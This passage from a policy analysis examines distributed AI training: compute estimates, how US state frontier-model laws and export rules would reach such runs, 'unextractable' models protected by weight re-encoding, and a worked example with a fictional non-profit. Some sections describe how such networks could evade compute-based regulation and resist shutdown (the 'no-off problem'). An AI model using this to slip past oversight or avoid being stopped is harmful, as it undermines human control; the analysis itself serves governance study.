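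Even the smaller network would need changes to the method. In Covenant-72B, every node downloaded every other node's updates, so each node's download grew with the number of nodes. With 200 nodes and a 72-billion-parameter model, each node would download almost 400 gigabytes per round. For a model of Marin's total size, 535 billion parameters, the download would be about seven times larger, and the model would not fit in a node's memory. The project would have to average the updates before sending them out and split the model's layers among several machines.

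### What the run would produce

With ordinary methods, a run the size of Covenant-72B produces a model two or three generations behind the open models of December 2026. DeepSeek V3, which came out two years earlier, took about seven times as much compute. Covenant-72B's chat version also handles only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few for the long coding tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo compete. The larger run sized above would produce a better model, but it would only roughly match Marin.

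Better training methods could change this more than extra machines would. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base version with $500,000 of compute. At the H100 speed and price assumed earlier, that is about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than Covenant-72B used. A network no larger than those that already exist might therefore be able to train a competitive base model, if Magic's methods still work when nodes exchange compressed updates every 20 minutes. Nobody has yet reported trying this.

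Distributed training could already produce the kind of smaller, single-field model Brukhman hopes for. Covenant's network could train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about ten days. A central cluster could do the same training for about $83,000 in chip time at the price assumed earlier, so a project would need a reason other than cost to spread the work over the internet.

### Data and post-training

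Covenant AI turned its base model into a chatbot by training it, outside the distributed run, on another 14.8 billion tokens of example conversations and tasks. The chatbot beat those based on K2 and Llama 2 at following instructions and on a set of hard mathematics problems, but it scored well below the K2 chatbot on school mathematics and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. The training examples contained no long chains of reasoning, which current models learn to produce in post-training.

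Reinforcement learning, the usual way to teach such reasoning, is easier to do over the internet than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempted answers, which each machine can do independently, sending back only text. The machines can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they do not have to wait for every update. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 nodes in this way, and the nodes generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

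The harder part is finding good tasks for the model to practise on, which both distributed projects and Marin are short of. Distributed projects also rely on others for ordinary training text. Covenant-72B and the Pluralis models used public web collections, which such projects can keep using but which will become outdated. Covenant-72B also took its tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, from Google's Gemma 3, and Pluralis-8B took its tokeniser from Meta's Llama 3.

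Distributed networks have often started from a model whose weights a company had already released, to get something useful sooner. INTELLECT-2 began with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. After Consilience, Nous Research announced it would use its network to train a version of its Hermes 4 model on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

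## Checking which rules would also reach a distributed run

Brukhman's point that nobody can seize a worldwide network matters less if a government can act against the network's organiser. All the large distributed runs so far have had an organiser that a regulator could identify and contact. Covenant AI, Nous Research and Pluralis choose the training data and run the coordinating software for their runs, and Pluralis takes applications from people who want to help plan future ones.

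Training without an organiser may become possible. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain that a network can depend on a central party either because all updates pass through one server or because one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. They found no training network free of both dependencies, though Prime Intellect had made that its goal. Covenant AI's network survived its founder's departure from Bittensor, but somebody still had to organise the restart.

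### Who counts as the developer

The state frontier-model laws apply to a "person" who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP or initiates its training. On any ordinary reading, a company that designs a run, picks the data and invites others to join has initiated the training. The New York State Senate's text defines "person" to include joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert", and the Illinois General Assembly used the same phrase. A group without a company could therefore be a developer in both states. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define "person", so a court would have to look elsewhere in California law.

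Courts have already considered who is liable for the actions of a loosely organised online group. In 2023 a federal court in California held that Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by the votes of its token holders, was a "person" under commodities law. Nobody appeared to defend the group, and the court fined it about $640,000 and ordered it to shut down. A year later another judge in the same district allowed a claim that Lido DAO, a similar group, was a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. The judge let the claim proceed against investors accused of helping to run the group, but not against one whose role the plaintiff had failed to show. By analogy, someone who lends a graphics card to a distributed run for a week faces little legal risk, while someone who owns a share of the model and votes on its future is closer to being a partner.

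The California and New York definitions count the computing power "the person has used", so a participant who supplied a thousandth of a run would not individually be a frontier developer. The Illinois definition lacks those words and, read literally, could cover everyone who helped train the model. A court would probably hesitate to require transparency reports from a thousand participants about one model. Companies that only host or use someone else's model are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

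### Whose compute and income count

All three laws define a frontier model by the total compute used to train it, so dividing the training among machines with different owners does not bring a model below the threshold. An organiser has probably "used" its contributors' machines in the same sense that a company uses chips it rents, but no court has ruled on this.

The threshold is stricter for distributed runs in one respect, because it is based on the number of operations, regardless of how efficiently a run uses them. By the penalty formula given earlier, a distributed run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with 1,600 copies of the model would use about 4.2 times the compute of a central run that produced an equally good model. The central run would take about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and none of the three laws would apply to it.

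The revenue threshold, however, excludes a group of volunteers with no income from the definition of a large developer. The group therefore has only the lighter duties, which include avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the fines do not apply to it. Its members' revenue would count if they were affiliates, but an affiliate must control the developer, be controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. If a court treated the whole group as the developer, it would have to decide whether the members' revenue counted even if they were not affiliates.

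This leniency may not last. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. When the state reviews the law's definitions each year, it must also consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is hard for a run with hundreds of anonymous participants.

SB 53's whistleblower protections also fit pooled training poorly. They cover employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents, so a volunteer who noticed something dangerous in the training data would not be protected.

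### Weights and updates sent to peers abroad

In a run like Covenant-72B's, leaving an American node's changes in cloud storage for a participant in Germany to collect would count as an export under 15 C.F.R. § 734.13. If an export needs permission, BIS's export rules also require permission to release the same technology by handing over the means of access, such as a password. If the German participant passes the file on to Japan, that is a re-export, which the rules can also cover. One node's changes are not a working model, but anyone with the starting weights can combine the two, so Commerce could reasonably treat the changes as technology.

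Few of these exports would need a licence, because ordinary weights are most likely EAR99. The exceptions depend mainly on who receives the weights. If Zhipu joined an American-led run, sending it unpublished weights would require a licence because it is on the Entity List, and sending them to an embargoed country generally would too. A company that shares weights with a few partners can check each one, but nobody checks the participants in a run open to anyone, like Covenant-72B's. An organiser could comply by screening participants, but that would make the run less open.

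Publishing every checkpoint (each saved copy of the weights) would change most of this. If the organiser posts the checkpoints and updates where anybody may read and copy them, they meet the test for published technology, and the regulations no longer cover sending them to a peer abroad. Commerce could still argue that each new checkpoint was unpublished until somebody posted it, and send the organiser an "is informed" letter. The earlier checkpoints would stay public, so other people could continue training from them. The letter would directly bind only the organiser, and Commerce would probably have to write to the other American participants or issue a rule to bind them all.

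Some restrictions on participants apply even when the model is public. Covenant AI's contributors earned tokens, for example, and Americans may not pay a person under blocking sanctions.

Under the state laws, by contrast, sharing a model mainly to develop it is not deployment, so sending weights between nodes requires no transparency report. Posting a checkpoint for everyone to use requires a report once the training has passed 10^26 FLOP. Later checkpoints need another report only if they are substantially modified.

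### Rules that apply at release

A ban on publishing, hosting or using a model generally applies however the model was trained. If a law forbids American platforms to host weights above a certain size, Hugging Face must remove a volunteer project's model just as it would Amazon's. Similarly, if reports of the Senate draft are accurate, its power to block unsafe models would depend on what a model can do.

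With Covenant-72B's method, every node holds a complete copy of the weights, so by the end of training people in several countries have the model. This gives a distributed run an advantage over a company that keeps one set of weights on its own servers. The company can obey an American order completely, but an American order to the organiser of a distributed run does not bind a German participant under German law. American export rules might still apply to that participant's copy, but weights that machines in five countries produced together have no obvious country of origin.

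Origin also matters for the measures against China. Updates computed on a machine in Shanghai might fall under the import ban in Hawley's bill, and the bill's research ban would cover a run that a Chinese university joined. To apply the Pentagon's purchasing rules, officials would have to decide whether a model counted as Chinese if a few per cent of its computing came from China, and the run's organiser might not know the percentage.

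Chip controls apply to distributed runs before any of these other rules do. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new training methods need less communication but just as much computation, so restricting chips still restricts training. They suggest also considering memory speed and the connections between chips inside a machine when setting export controls.

### Models that nobody can extract

Some distributed models would never be released. Pluralis's plan to pay contributors through ownership fails if a participant can take the weights and offer the model more cheaply elsewhere. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) therefore proposed requiring a credential to use the model. Contributors would earn credentials in proportion to the computation they supplied and could sell them to users. Users' requests would pass through the participants' machines,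 each holding only a few of the model's layers.

An attacker could still leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every part. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by re-encoding the parts every so often, so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. A version with single numbers shows how:

1. One machine multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply by 12.
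2. The machines pick a random number, say 3. The first multiplies its weight by 3 and the second divides its own by 3. The weights are now 18 and 2/3, and the product is still 12.
3. At the next re-encoding they pick 5, which gives 90 and 2/15. The product is 12 again.
4. An attacker who took 18 from the first machine earlier and takes 2/15 from the second now gets a product of 2.4, which is useless.

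In a real model the weights are matrices. If V is the last matrix on one machine and U is the first on the next, the machines generate a random invertible matrix M, replace V with VM and U with M⁻¹U, and then delete M. The model's output doesn't change, because M and M⁻¹ cancel.

For a transformer, the design behind most language models, Long and colleagues give the attacker's approximate chance of collecting a matching set as:

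chance ≈ (t − 2) × (3pR)^S

Here t is the number of re-encodings, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of the model and S is the number of parts in each copy. Suppose there are 10 copies of a 20-part model and the attacker controls 0.1% of the machines. Without re-encoding, the attacker would probably have every part after about 100 rounds of leaving and rejoining. With re-encoding, the chance of getting every part is about 4 in 10^25 after a million rounds. That chance rises to about 1 in 29,000 if the attacker controls 1% of the machines, so the protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share grows.

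In tests by Long and colleagues, two small models, with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, predicted text almost exactly as well after 10,000 re-encodings as before. At the lower numerical precision common in practice, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless the machines kept a more precise copy on disk. Re-encoding every 30 seconds slowed the model's answers by about 3% and used 10% more graphics memory. It added 1.6% to training time.

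They also simulated an attacker who had collected all the parts of a 1-billion-parameter model at different times and then trained the mismatched parts as one model. The combined model began no better than a random one. Training it to a set level of accuracy took at least 60% of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch. This is a strong deterrent, but it falls short of Long's own 2024 requirement that extraction should cost more than training a new model. All the tests ran on a single machine, so they do not show how well the method would work against real attackers on a real network.

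### Whether such a model is open

Such a model is not open-weight, so its users cannot run it privately, the way Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 in July, or keep a copy in case the network closes. Long acknowledges this loss in *A Third Path* but calls it a "single compromise". He argues that today's open-weight models are not open source either, whereas in his design the code and data can be public, anyone can contribute to training, and everybody keeps access to the model.

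This is a fair criticism of what companies now release, but Marin already publishes its data, code and logs along with its weights. Long also claims that his approach is easier to audit than published weights, but Long and colleagues undercut that claim by conceding that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights. They warn that it could help someone host harmful services without fear of a takedown, and propose that participants monitor the model together and publish the results.

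Keeping the weights hidden also subjects the project to more laws. The parts that participants receive are not published, so the export exclusion does not cover sending them abroad. Selling access counts as deployment under the state laws, and a successful network could pass $500 million in revenue and become a large developer. In New York, a large developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of the model changes. If trading credentials counted as a change of ownership, the developer might have to file constantly.

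### The no-off problem

Long argues that a model spread over many paid participants would keep running as long as enough of them stayed online to hold all its parts. He calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. To stop a dangerous model, the participants would have to give up their income and withdraw at about the same time, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them.

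Long suggests that outsiders might be able to ruin a training run by joining it and submitting bad updates if the network checks only a sample of the work. Better checking would prevent this and might leave physical disruption of the network as the only option. Protecting honest runs from sabotage would therefore also make dangerous runs harder to stop.

Long nevertheless concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall risk. He expects it to keep a few companies and governments from controlling the output of everyone's models. He also expects it to reduce the pressure to race, because cooperating would produce better models than competing. Public training data would make planted behaviour easier to find. Because nobody could take the whole model, nobody could quietly remove its safeguards, and changes would need the agreement of many participants.

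The argument about racing depends on distributed networks outgrowing the largest companies, which they are far from doing. The argument about safeguards applies only to models whose weights participants can't extract. A distributed run that published its weights would have the same problem with modified copies as any other open release. The no-off problem would also be different. Governments can still act against the data centres that run large open models, but Kryś and colleagues note that a network serving the model from participants' machines could remove that point of control.

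Existing networks are easier to stop than the one Long describes. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its 2026 model on its own machines, so it could have ended the run by switching them off. Without such an operator, a government would have to act against individual participants. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction certain self-running programs of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash, because nobody could own them. But the ruling concerned a law about property, and in 2025 a jury convicted one of the service's developers of conspiracy.

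### Proposals to cover distributed training

Supporters and critics of distributed training largely agree that it could weaken regulation based on computing power. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents this as a purpose of the technology. It says that governments can regulate compute because it is concentrated and easy to detect, and that a distributed protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". Long also writes that decentralisation "circumvents centralized governance efforts".

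Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that a rule that works by watching large data centres cannot control models small enough for a distributed network to train. At present that means models of about the size of Covenant-72B, far below the threshold in the state laws. This gap supports the judgement in the title of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, though the article adds "yet".

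Some governance researchers want rules in place before the gap closes. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers who dislike regulation could arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring. He recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging whistleblowers, and limiting both the speed and the memory of unregistered clusters. Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees its full size. They favour identity checks on cloud customers and better monitoring of workloads, which would work only if the providers shared information.

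The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would go further. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed international agreement to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each node in Covenant-72B's network, the more powerful of the two, had at least eight B200s, with a combined theoretical speed of about 18 H100s, so every node would have to be registered. Pluralis's network was closer to home computing, and most of its outside contributors would not have to register, since the whole pool had the speed of about 40 H100s.

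Critics object that such rules would need far too much surveillance. Mueller argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would mean controlling computing in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to clusters of advanced chips, which few households own. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical of thresholds as a basis for rules that impose costs on developers.

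Kryś and colleagues suggest comparing the risk decentralisation adds with the risk from models people can already get, without taking a position on whether decentralisation is good or bad. They think governments may not need to intervene if distributed models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve. On the evidence so far, their approach is the better guide. Registering every Covenant-sized node would impose a real burden to control models much weaker than those anyone can download from Moonshot or Amazon. The case for registration would be stronger if a distributed run approached 10^26 FLOP, or if better training methods made small runs dangerous.

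### Two runs under each rule

Suppose Alder, a fictional non-profit in Colorado, leads two training runs with participants in the United States, Canada, Germany, Japan and China. The Chinese participant is a university. Alder has no revenue, keeps the weights within the network during training, and plans to publish the final ones under Apache 2.0. The smaller run takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as Covenant-72B. The larger takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Completing it in a year would take about 1,600 nodes like Covenant's, more than 90 times the average number active in that run.

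The table treats proposed measures as if they were in force. The release law in the last row is invented. It comes from the comparison of open-model sources and applies above 10^24 FLOP.

| Measure | Run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Do not apply | Transparency report and incident reports; no framework, audits or fines, because Alder has no revenue |
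| Export rules during training | No licence for most participants; one needed for the Chinese university if it is on the Entity List | Same |
| "Is informed" letter | Could delay the release, on a disputed legal basis | Same, and Commerce would have more reason to send one |
| Hawley's S. 321 | Bars research with the Chinese university; its updates may be illegal imports | Same |
| Section 1532 | Pentagon may have to decide whether the model is Chinese | Same |
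| Senate draft | Probably does not apply | Government could block the release if it judged the model unsafe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Does not apply | Does not apply: the computing costs enough, but Alder earns too little |
| General release law above 10^24 FLOP | Does not apply | Americans may not publish or host the weights |

Alder's smaller run avoids most of these rules because of its size, and a company training the same model in a data centre would avoid them too. Its larger run gets some relief because Alder has no revenue. That relief would be hard to keep, since the computing would cost about $280 million at the price assumed earlier. If volunteers and donors covered the cost, Alder would still not be subject to the fines. If it sold access instead and earned more than $500 million in a year, it would become a large developer the following year, with the same duties as Tamarack.

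Removing the Chinese university would put both runs outside Hawley's bill and settle the Pentagon's question. The general release law would still bar Alder and its American contributors from publishing the larger model, though the German participant could publish it on a German server.
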